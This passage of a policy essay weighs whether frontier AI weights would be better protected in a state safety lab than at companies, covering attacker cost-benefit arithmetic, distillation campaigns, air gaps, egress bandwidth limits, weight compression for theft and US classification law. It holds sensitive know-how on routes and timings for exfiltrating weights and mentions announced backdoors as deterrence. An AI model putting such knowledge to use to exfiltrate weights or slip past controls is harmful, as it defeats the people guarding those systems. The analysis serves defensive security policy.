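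Companies can also pay for very good security staff. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies, including the CIA in OpenAI's case. A state lab would have trouble matching the companies' offers, because the main US federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, although some agencies can pay more. The recruits know how foreign services operate, but they no longer have the legal powers of their old jobs or access to the agencies' latest intelligence on current operations. Rosen wants the government to fill part of this gap by giving companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

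Another advantage is that companies can change their systems quickly. Anthropic closed off the contractors' access the day it learned of it, without a procurement process or a new law. But quick changes also leave outdated parts in place, such as the instructions that launched unmonitored agents on sensitive machines. Speed helps most once a company has noticed a problem, and the cases above suggest that companies are worse at noticing problems than at responding to them.

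On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which is evidence that a company in a race will sometimes slow down voluntarily. But putting up shielded buildings or redesigning chips takes years, so a delay this short can't take Anthropic from SL3 to SL5. The company also plans "moonshot R&D for security" to find unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, but according to thezvi it has reported only marginal progress on this and related plans.

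The argument that companies underinvest in security seems right about protection against states, and weaker for ordinary crime, where the company bears more of the loss. But it is a reason to make companies spend more, which a government can do without training its own model.

### A company with government help

Governments have several ways of strengthening a company's defences, which differ mainly in how much choice they leave the company.

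The mildest option is to offer help and let the company decide what to do with it. This would include the threat assessments that Rosen recommends and the federal technical and financial support that *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends. It could start quickly, and a public subsidy makes sense if the public gets most of the benefit. In the made-up example above, a grant of just over $300 million a year would be enough to make the $500 million measure worthwhile for the company. But a company could accept the warnings and the money and still refuse to isolate its researchers from the internet, and the government would have no way to make it do so.

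A government can demand stronger security when it is the customer. The American government already requires defence contractors to meet security standards if they handle certain sensitive information. Anthropic's February report lists Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that run in Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret material. All users must have at least a Secret clearance and work from officially approved networks. These conditions protect the copies in those clouds, but a thief who wanted a similar model could still go after the commercial version. Contract conditions therefore help much less than requirements that cover the whole company.

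The firmest approach is a legal requirement that applies whether or not the company wants government business. For the North American electricity grid, an industry body drafts the security standards, and in the United States a federal regulator makes them binding, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. Having engineers who know the equipment write the rules helps keep them workable, but an industry that drafts its own standards might make them too lenient. A further problem with AI is that the few companies at the frontier would be both the main experts and the only firms affected.

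Nuclear power stations have a stricter regime. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the kind of armed attack that owners must be able to repel, and stages mock assaults on each plant at least once every three years. A similar regime for AI could require companies to withstand a class 4 operation, and government teams could test them by trying to steal the weights. The same teams could test a state lab, which would allow a direct comparison with the companies.

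US nuclear rules excuse plant owners from having to build in protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. Anthropic sets a similar limit on what it protects against. This is sensible for a power station, because the armed forces defend against foreign armies. The FBI can investigate spies who target AI weights, and intelligence agencies can pass on warnings, but no public body is responsible for guarding a company's servers against a foreign intelligence service. To protect companies from foreign states, the government would have to do some of that work itself, or require a level of defence that it doesn't ask of nuclear plants and probably help pay for it.

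The quality of the help would also matter. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The hearing went beyond AI to whether the intelligence agencies had adapted since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its witnesses included H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser (IANS, 2026). The criticism applies to a state lab at least as much as to a company, because both would depend on the same agencies to learn which foreign services were after them and how. If those agencies are slow to notice that a foreign service has approached an engineer at Anthropic, they could be just as slow when the engineer works for the government.

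## Whether state ownership makes weights more worth stealing

A state lab that halves a spy's chance of success gains nothing if it also attracts twice as many attempts. The number of attempts depends largely on target value, or what the thief stands to gain. To see how state ownership affects that value, suppose the government buys a company's frontier model and moves the only copy into a state safety lab without changing any of the weights.

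A model is normally worth stealing mostly for what it can do, such as finding software flaws or speeding up research. Stealing a state's model might also reveal how the state tests models, what secret data it trains them on and which weaknesses it has found. The model's existence is also a clue to the state's priorities.

When a government buys a frontier model, news of the sale may lead rivals to think the weights are worth more than they had assumed. Rivals can learn this without stealing anything. The sale changes nothing else at first. The model's capabilities stay the same, and the weights contain no new secrets because the lab has not yet trained the model on any.

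The argument that foreign services will try harder to steal the file after the sale has three premises:

1. Rivals read state ownership as a sign that the model is important.
2. State weights may come to hold secrets that company weights do not.
3. Governments treat each other's secrets as fair game, but have at least promised to leave companies' commercial secrets alone.

Each of these premises would give the conclusion some support on its own, so the argument doesn't depend on all of them being true. The point about fair game is more about the consequences of stealing the weights than their value, but both affect the decision to steal them.

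### What rivals would infer from a state lab

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to react strongly to a state project. They discuss a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The government would use emergency powers to send AI chips to a desert compound. They point out that satellites could easily observe the compound. They think it "would inevitably raise alarm", and that China would act before the project succeeded.

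One account describes rivals' possible responses to a frontier AI project as a ladder of escalation. Rivals first spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings, then steal the weights or secretly spoil training runs. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres, physical attacks and wider hostilities. By this reasoning, rivals have a reason to spy on a state lab even if they don't want to use its model, because they need to know whether the model is about to give its owner a decisive advantage. A spy who gets in to check on the research's progress may then be well placed to copy the weights.

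However, the project in this scenario alarms rivals mainly because it aims for permanent dominance over other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues say that large corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own. A safety lab that doesn't seek dominance should alarm rivals less, if they believe its stated aims. They might not, because a frontier model trained for safety research can do much the same things as one trained for war.

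Strict security could make rivals less willing to believe what the lab says about its work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that moving researchers to an isolated site would increase the risk of escalation, so better defences could make a lab a more attractive target. They suggest reassuring rivals through inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying with its promises. Inspections would reduce the need to spy for reassurance but not the desire to copy a useful model, and the lab would also have to secure the inspectors' equipment.

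Some Americans already read state ownership in China this way. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, suggests that nationalising the Chinese AI industry might be an even greater escalation than sabotaging American developers, partly because pooling the country's AI computing power could produce a much stronger competitor. He cites an estimate that all Chinese owners together have about a fifth as much of it as Google, spread among dozens of developers and universities. Nationalisation would then change capability as well as ownership, whereas the overnight sale changes only ownership, so rivals who infer a change in capability from the sale are mistaken.

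How much a government purchase raises a model's apparent value depends on what rivals already know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign service knows little about an unreleased model and sees a 10% chance that it is a breakthrough worth 550 units and a 90% chance that it is an ordinary model worth 50. The model's expected value to the service is 0.1 × 550 + 0.9 × 50 = 100. Then the government buys the model, and the service believes governments are three times as likely to buy a breakthrough as an ordinary model. The odds of a breakthrough rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, and the expected value rises to 0.25 × 550 + 0.75 × 50 = 175.

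A government purchase would add much less to the weights' appeal as a target if the company had already been selling access to the model. Foreign services could have tested the model themselves, so they would learn little about its abilities from the purchase.

Taking a model off the market can also make its weights more worth stealing, because rivals can no longer imitate it by training on its outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report that six Chinese developers have distilled American models this way since at least late 2024, collecting billions of tokens of output, often through intermediaries that hide who is asking. If the state lab closes its model to customers, stealing the weights becomes the main way to get the model's abilities. But the same is true of a model that a company keeps for internal use, so this incentive comes from having no customers, not from state ownership.

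### Secrets in the weights and beside them

If a state lab trained a model on secret documents, a thief might be able to recover parts of them by questioning the stolen copy, because language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The lab would have reasons to use such documents, for instance to find out how much a model could help with weapons work if someone gave it expert material. A company could do the same under a government contract, but a state lab could get the documents more easily.

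Secrets about testing are mostly stored outside the weights. A lab testing whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon needs secret knowledge to grade the answers, but grading them does not put that knowledge into the model. The questions, scores and lists of known weaknesses are separate files, often much smaller than the weights and easier to steal. A foreign intelligence service might well want these files more than the weights, since they would show what the government knows and fears.

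The American government is already collecting this kind of material without a state lab. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and asked companies to let the government examine new models before the companies share them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. A state lab would add to this collection, as would a larger programme for testing companies' models.

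Company weights can also reveal weaknesses that matter to the state. Someone who steals a model's weights can test the model as often as he likes, without the owner noticing, to find inputs that make it fail. Those inputs are most useful against a model people rely on, and the American military and intelligence agencies rely on companies' models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, described these models in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations as technology the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". A research model that no agency uses would be less helpful for planning an attack on the government than a commercial model its analysts use every day.

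Only some state labs, therefore, would have weights that contain secrets. The weights would reveal little more than a company's if the lab never trained on secret material and stored its test results elsewhere. But a lab that trains on intelligence reports would have weights containing information a company normally doesn't have, and they would keep becoming more valuable to steal after the sale.

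### Research versions without safeguards

A safety lab would probably keep versions of its model that don't refuse dangerous requests, because its researchers would want to know the worst the model could do. These versions are probably not much more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than the ordinary model. Hendrycks and colleagues note that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and for a service with competent engineers this is a small job compared with the theft.

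A model without safeguards is worth more to a thief, but at most by what it would cost to remove the safeguards. If a model without safeguards is worth 100 units and removing them costs 1, the version with safeguards is worth at least 99. Companies also keep versions without safeguards, because models normally learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training and copies saved earlier lack that training.

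Some research versions, however, would be worth more to a thief than the original model. If a company kept dangerous biology out of the training data, a thief would need expertise and suitable data to put the knowledge back. A research version that already had it would save the thief that work. So would a version that the lab had trained to be as good as possible at breaking into computers in order to measure the danger. Other experiments might produce a model that is worth less than the original, such as one trained to deceive its users, which would be less useful to a spy.

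A version without safeguards would help a terrorist group more than a state, because the group might lack the skills to remove them itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. A state that steals such a model has some reason to keep it to itself, but the original owner can't control how well that state guards its copy.

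### Governments' secrets as fair game

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding that neither country would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). This covered trade secrets and other confidential business information. Obama told reporters that the American government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain" (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

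The United States has long distinguished spying for national security, which it practises, from spying to help its companies, which it condemns. China appeared to be accepting this distinction for the first time, according to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress. The briefing also reported doubts about whether China's promise reflected its military's intentions.

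The understanding did not cover ordinary spying on governments, as James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, said that month, according to CyberScoop's *Clapper not optimistic on China cyber deal*. He and others had been just as frank about the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which they attributed to China. In Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach*, Clapper says that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that American spies would not have hesitated to do the same. Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, called the records "a legitimate foreign intelligence target", as Wittes (2015) reported in *Michael Hayden*. He thought the shame lay with the United States for failing to protect them.

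The 2015 promise depends on the thief's purpose, not on who owns the file, so the overnight sale does not by itself move the file from a protected category to an unprotected one, although these remarks suggest it does. If a Chinese intelligence service stole a company's weights to break into American networks, its purpose would not be to help Chinese businesses, and the promise would not have applied even before the sale. If it stole a state lab's weights to pass them to a Chinese company, it would arguably still break the promise.

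American rules have a similar gap. President Biden's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) lists the purposes for which agencies may collect foreign communications and data. If a foreign government bought a model from one of its companies, the new owner would fall under the first purpose, which is to understand the capabilities and activities of foreign governments and the bodies they control. Even before the sale, agencies could take the company's trade secrets to protect national security, though not to give American firms an advantage. An official could easily justify taking a frontier model on national security grounds, so the sale would change little about what American spies may take.

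The promise was also weak in practice. At a U.S. Senate hearing a few days after the announcement, Clapper told John McCain that he was not optimistic the agreement would end Chinese cyberattacks. He knew of no specific penalties for breaking it. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, told the senators that it was a confidence-building measure, not a treaty.

Later cases support some of this scepticism. Mahmood describes a campaign by a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, to steal aviation secrets from American and French companies, which ran from about 2013 to 2018, well past the promise. Xu recruited people inside the companies, which a promise about theft by computer does not cover, but he also coordinated hacking attempts. The distillation campaigns are a less clear case. The NSA, CISA and FBI think the Chinese government was likely aware of them, but awareness does not amount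 to backing them, and the developers were mostly buying access under false pretences.

The file therefore loses very little legal or diplomatic protection in the sale, because it had little to begin with. The loss could be larger against a thief that cares about the commercial norm, such as the intelligence service of a close ally. An ally might hesitate to steal from an American company but regard quiet spying on an American government lab as normal.

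### Retaliation

Stealing from a state could bring harsher punishment than stealing from a company, which would make a state lab a less attractive target. A government might treat the theft of its weights as an attack on the country and respond with sanctions or cyberattacks.

The American public record from those years suggests the opposite. Clapper told senators in January 2017 that the main response to the personnel office hack had been to repair the damage by warning the people at risk and improving defences, as C4ISRNET (2017) reported. He called the hack espionage rather than an attack, and said that countries that spy should be careful about throwing stones. By contrast, the Justice Department had charged five Chinese military hackers in 2014 with spying on six American organisations in nuclear power, metals and solar energy. Rollins and colleagues describe an order of April 2015 that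 also allowed sanctions for large thefts of trade secrets for commercial advantage, though officials had not used it by that October. The threat of such sanctions may have helped produce Xi's promise.

Officials also had a reason to avoid retaliating strongly. Work told the U.S. Senate hearing that the government kept decisions about retaliatory cyberattacks at the national level, as it does with nuclear weapons, because of the risk of escalation. This record is short, and it would not include secret retaliation. A government might also react much more strongly to losing a frontier model than to losing personnel files. Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of weights a rung above ordinary spying on their ladder, alongside covert sabotage. But a foreign service judging by past cases would not expect state ownership to bring a heavier penalty, and might expect a lighter one.

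### Companies as top-priority targets

State ownership can't make foreign services want model weights much more if they already want companies' weights as badly as anything else they might steal. The US government has already signalled publicly, twice, that it regards companies' models as matters of national security. In October 2024 a White House memorandum made intelligence on competitors' operations against American AI developers a "top-tier intelligence priority". President Trump replaced it in June 2026 with one that also orders the protection of frontier models from theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

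This shows what American officials fear, which is only indirect evidence of what foreign services are doing. Direct evidence is limited, but OpenAI has reported that a Chinese group known as SweetSpecter has tried since at least 2024 to get into the company with tailored phishing emails. Mahmood also reports that China has taken the passports of researchers at DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, so governments can treat a developer as strategically important without owning it.

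According to AI Frontiers, rivals would consider nearly any effort justified against an American state project, but leading companies face the same challenge because they are trying to build the same technology. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's framework, told the magazine that a state project would need SL5 protection only if it were important enough to protect from states' top-priority operations. He would presumably apply the same test to a company.

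A state lab could easily be a less valuable target than a company. The overnight sale gives it a frontier model, but a lab that had to train its own might never reach the frontier, or might fall behind after its first success. In April 2026, Mahmood put the American lead over China at about seven months, so if the lab were a year behind the best American companies, a Chinese intelligence service would already have better models at home. Other countries' services would also have little reason to steal the lab's model, because Chinese developers release the weights of near-frontier models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A thief might still want the lab's secrets or unusual designs, but the lab would be a much less valuable target.

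### The attacker's choice

An intelligence service has to weigh the value of the weights against the difficulty of getting them. Let p be the chance that an operation succeeds, V the value of the weights to the thief, and C the cost of trying, including any retaliation it expects. The expected gain is pV − C. Suppose an operation against a company has a 40% chance of success and costs 5 units, while one against a better-defended state lab has a 10% chance and costs 15. If the file is worth 100 in either place, the gains are:

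- Company: 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35
- State lab: 0.1 × 100 − 15 = −5

The service would attack the company and leave the state lab alone. Attacking the lab would be worthwhile only if its file were worth more than 150 (0.1 × 150 − 15 = 0), and the file would have to be worth 500 to be as attractive a target as the company's (0.1 × 500 − 15 = 35).

The relevant threshold depends on whether the service has to choose between targets. A leading cyber power can run so many standard operations that it can attack almost anything that promises a gain, so the threshold is 150. If the theft would take one of its few top-priority operations, the service has to choose between the lab and the company, and the threshold is closer to 500.

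In the earlier example, the signal from state ownership raised the file's expected value from 100 to 175. An attack on the lab then becomes just worthwhile, with a gain of 2.5, but the company remains a far more attractive target. If 5 of the lab's 15 units of cost were for retaliation that the service has no reason to expect, the cost would fall to 10 and the first threshold, the value at which an attack on the lab breaks even, would fall to 100. Fairly small changes can therefore decide whether the service attacks the lab at all, but only a very large one would make the lab the better target.

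The lab could also try to reduce V. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies announce, truthfully or not, that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, so that a thief who used the model might expose itself to attack. The announcement might be more convincing from a lab backed by an intelligence agency. If the warning cut the file's value by a fifth, from 175 to 140, the attack would no longer be worthwhile. But the warning would not deter a thief who only wanted to study the model, and it would be awkward for a safety lab that wanted outside scientists to trust its models.

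All this assumes that the state lab is much better defended than the company. If its defences were only as good, the thief could expect to gain 0.4 × 175 − 5 = 65 from trying to steal a file worth 175, nearly double the 35 it could expect from the company.

A rival that feared permanent defeat might value the weights at 1,000. It would then attack the state lab despite its defences, for a gain of 85. But it would have the same reason to fear the model if a company held it, and attacking the company would bring a gain of 395.

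## Who and what must have access to the weights

The chance of theft depends on the target's value, its defences and its exposure, meaning the number of routes to the weights. A poorly guarded file that nobody touches can be safer than a well-guarded one in constant use. In a hypothetical example, two routes lead to a file on a drive in an office safe, and the defences on each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10%. For a company with forty routes, each with a 1% chance of failure, it is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%.

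A model has to be running before a company can sell it or a lab can study it, so the comparison depends on how much each use has to expose the weights.

### Customers and the internet

A company that sells a frontier model to the public needs a copy of the weights wherever it runs the model, which may be in many data centres, some owned by other firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer other developers' models to their cloud customers. When someone uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's service, the request goes to Amazon, not Anthropic, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Every site has its own technicians and administrators, and its machines must process requests from the public around the clock.

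The strongest argument for expecting a state lab's weights to be safer is that a lab that only does research could keep them at one site behind an air gap. Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers that "there's not a reliable way to connect something to the internet" and know that nobody can use the connection to extract an AI system's weights, at least currently. He contrasted this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have taught engineers that a system can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models, and researchers have already extracted parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

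Those parts were far from a whole model, and Nevo was describing what was known in April 2025, which doesn't prove that a safe connection is impossible. But Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said a month later that it was an open question whether a company could keep serving a model at all at SL5. She also argued that complex systems give attackers more to exploit, so reaching SL5 requires radically simpler ones. A lab with no customers could do without public interfaces, customer accounts and the systems that spread requests across data centres.

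Companies can use air gaps too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, adds that the company keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection. A company could hold an unreleased model the same way, but it would give up a lot, because a model that writes code is most useful when thousands of engineers can reach it, and the company will eventually want to sell it.

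If a state lab's model were at the frontier, other government agencies would ask to use it, and the lab would be tempted to agree. Each agency would bring more people and connections, so the lab could keep its exposure low only by refusing them.

### Distillation

Customers' access also allows distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the "student") on the answers of another (the "teacher"). The technique has ordinary uses, such as Google's distillation of its larger Gemini models into the cheaper, faster Gemini Flash (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Developers can also use the teacher to grade the student's work or remove errors from the student's training data.

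A distilled model has its own weights, which may differ in number and arrangement from the original's, so AI Frontiers is misleading when it describes distillation as partly reconstructing a model's weights. Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training its own model. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that the distiller sees the original model's answers but not what produces them. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including any that a distiller wouldn't have thought to ask about.

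Distillation is much easier than stealing weights, and Chinese developers have apparently done it on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to CNAS, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges totaled between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Lawfare reported that Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

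In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation that names these four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the American models they targeted. Moonshot, for instance, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The companies sent their requests through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, services that resell access to many models, and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

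Large campaigns almost certainly took place, since OpenAI and Google have reported similar ones, but it is less clear how much they helped. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. Toner, who testified five months earlier, thought distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful, yet DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, compared with 13 million for MiniMax. The advisory also says that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train two of its models, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September.

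A lab without outside users would avoid distillation, which would protect its investment in the model but would not make the weights more secure. Setting up a state lab would also not reduce distillation overall, because companies would still be selling access to their own models.

### How much data has to leave

A lab that doesn't serve the public can also set a stricter limit on how fast data leaves its machines. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that such a limit has the advantage of working however the intruder got in. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over its network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way.

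A slower transfer also gives the defender more time to notice. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance per day of catching a theft in progress. A theft that takes 4.4 hours would go undetected about 99% of the time, and one that takes 18.5 days about 39% of the time.

How low the limit on outgoing data can go depends on how much has to leave for legitimate reasons. If a company sends 100 million people 5 kilobytes of text each per day (about 850 words), its limit has to be at least 500 gigabytes a day, which is enough to send out a full 2-terabyte copy of the weights every four days. A thief who used the whole limit would cut off the customers, and somebody would notice, so a careful thief would use a small share and take longer. But a research lab might need to send out only papers, graphs and test scores. With a limit of 10 megabytes a day, sending out the same weights would take about 550 years.

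These times are upper bounds, because a thief could compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes shrinking a small model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of performance. If the same were possible with a frontier model, the 18.5 days would fall to just over one day, and the lab's 550 years to 34. Theft from a lab with very little outgoing traffic could therefore remain slow even if compression improved a lot.

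A company might try to get closer to the lab's position by limiting how much its most capable model sends out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having that model give only yes-or-no answers to a weaker one, which would then write the full reply for the customer. In the paper's experiments, Haiku, a small Anthropic model, asked the larger Opus ten such questions about each problem. On the harder tests, this let Haiku solve between 7% and 38% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku originally couldn't, even though Opus had the correct answers. The results were about the same when Haiku answered its own questions, so much of the gain seems to have come from Haiku checking its own work. Customers paying for the stronger model would lose most of its advantage.

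Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, from May 2025, describes, among more than 100 security measures, "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that limit how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker already deep in its systems. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. OpenAI's reported practice of keeping systems offline by default controls which machines can send data rather than how fast they send it.

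Network limits don't stop stolen drives or leaked research ideas, and they leave other routes open too. A limit at a developer's own data centre doesn't protect copies at a cloud provider unless the provider also enforces one. Distillation gets past network limits as well, because the data leaves as ordinary answers to paying customers. At about four bytes per token, Lambert's token estimate comes to 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes of text, close to the size of the trillion-weight model.

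### What safety researchers have to reach

A safety lab needs access to its model's weights because much of its research involves looking inside the model. To find out how the model represents an idea such as deception, researchers record the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They also change some of those numbers to see how its behaviour changes, or retrain the model and compare the two versions. They can't do this work through a chat window, because their code has to run on, or connect to, the machines that hold the weights.

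Not every researcher needs to be able to copy the weights. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in AI labs "would not require direct read access" to the weights of the full frontier model, and that the strictest SL5 rules would affect only small groups. Researchers could test their methods on smaller models, then send the finished experiment to the protected machines, which would run it on the full model and return the results without letting them copy the weights.

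The results can be as large as the model. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 numbers for every token it reads. At two bytes per number, that is 2 megabytes per token, so recording the model's internal workings on a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, produces 2 terabytes. At the limit of 10 megabits per second, transferring this data to the researchers would take 18.5 days. The lab could raise the limit, which would help a thief just as much, or it could make researchers analyse the recordings inside the protected area and take out only summaries. The second option seems clearly better for security, but it requires more computers and people inside that area.

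Outgoing data is also harder to check at a government lab than at a company that sells text. An automated filter can test whether the answer sent to a customer looks like normal writing, but a large block of numbers from an experiment looks much like weights. An interface that lets researchers run any code they like is also hard to monitor. A single safety researcher may therefore create much more exposure than a single customer, but the lab might have a few hundred researchers, whose identities it knows, while a popular product has hundreds of millions of users.

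Retraining also adds to the number of files. If each experiment produces a full altered copy of the model, a lab that keeps fifty of them has fifty files to protect, most of them about as valuable as the original. Deleting them would reduce the exposure, but then nobody could check the experiments later.

Outside researchers will also want to check the lab's results, particularly if governments base rules on them. Toner describes an arrangement for companies that would also suit a lab, in which independent auditors work on the developer's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. This gives more people access to the weights but adds no new sites or internet connections. Checking would be slower if the visitors needed security clearances, and far fewer people could do it than if the lab sent out copies of the weights. The visits still carry some risk, but they are much easier to control than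 copies held at a dozen universities.

Companies already let some outsiders test their models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give American officials access to unreleased models. This exposes the weights only slightly more if the officials just send questions and read the answers, but it would expose them much more if the officials needed to examine the models' internals. The same is true of visitors to a state lab.

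### Dependence on companies

An air-gapped state lab would still depend on companies for its chips, networking equipment and much of its software. Thiergart told her audience that there is no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so SL5 will need other controls to compensate. The lab would probably buy from the same suppliers as OpenAI or Google, and a foreign service that had corrupted a component could compromise all of them. The air gap would still help, because it would make it harder for a corrupted chip to get data out of the lab. It would do less to prevent sabotage, since the chip could spoil a training run without sending anything out.

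The lab would also have to bring in trillions of words of data to train a frontier model, along with regular software updates. Some of this would come from firms with weaker security than the lab's. In April 2026, Toner told senators that hackers had recently taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. An intruder who can copy a supplier's data may also be able to alter it before delivery, although the theft itself doesn't expose anyone's weights. The lab would therefore need to inspect incoming data and software as well as anything that leaves.

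The lab would lose much of its security advantage over a company if it rented its computers from a cloud provider. Spies could then try to reach the weights through the provider's buildings and staff, and the lab would depend on the provider to maintain the air gap. To be sure of having fewer routes to its weights than a company does, the lab would need its own data centre and staff, which would make it slower and more expensive to set up.

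## What classification adds to security, and what it costs

A lab without customers can keep most people and machines away from its weights, but it needs rules to enforce this. Governments already have such rules in classification, the legal system by which officials mark information as secret and limit who may handle it. A company can copy many of these rules, but with less legal force.

### Levels, compartments and need to know

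The American classification rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The Obama White House's *21st Century Government* reproduces the order in full. It is still in force. Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, cited it as the source of the current rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

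The order sets three levels based on the harm an official could reasonably expect if the information got out. Confidential information would cause damage to national security, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which applies. The level therefore reflects expected harm, not how well the information is guarded. Officials could easily make a case for Top Secret if a lab's model were much better than any other at breaking into networks. The case would be weaker if anyone could download a Chinese model that was nearly as good.

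To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, which means an official has decided that the person requires that particular information for government work. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle its holder to read everything marked Top Secret.

For the most sensitive material, six senior officials, including the secretaries of defence and energy, can create a special access program, a compartment with stricter rules than its classification level normally requires. They may do so only if a law requires it, or if the threat is exceptional and the normal rules aren't enough. The number of people with access must be reasonably small. Frontier weights would seem to qualify, and a lab would probably want this status, because the order's ordinary rules direct agencies to make classified information "accessible to the maximum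 extent possible" to people who meet the conditions. Weights marked only Top Secret could therefore be open to more people than a careful company would allow.

Nuclear secrets have their own category, Restricted Data, which the order leaves to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. This category covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their explosive material and the use of that material to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has released it. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether it may treat a private citizen's work this way.

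### Why ownership matters

Congress has passed no equivalent of Restricted Data for AI, so whether most weights can be classified depends on the executive order. It sets four conditions. An authorised official must decide to classify the information, the information must fall into one of eight subject areas, and its disclosure must threaten identifiable damage. The government must also own or control the information, produce it, or have someone produce it on its behalf.

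A state lab's weights meet the ownership condition automatically. They would probably also fit the subject areas, which include the capabilities of systems and technological matters relating to national security. Weights that a company trains with its investors' money don't meet the ownership condition, however dangerous the model is. In the imagined overnight sale of a company's model to the government, the same weights would become eligible for classification.

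Company weights can still become classified if the government pays a company to train a model for it, or if a company retrains its model on secret documents under a contract. Anyone who restates classified information in a new form has to carry over its markings. Since models can reproduce passages from their training data, the retrained weights would probably inherit the documents' classification. The commercial version would stay unclassified, as would a model that the company trained for its own use, which a thief might want most.

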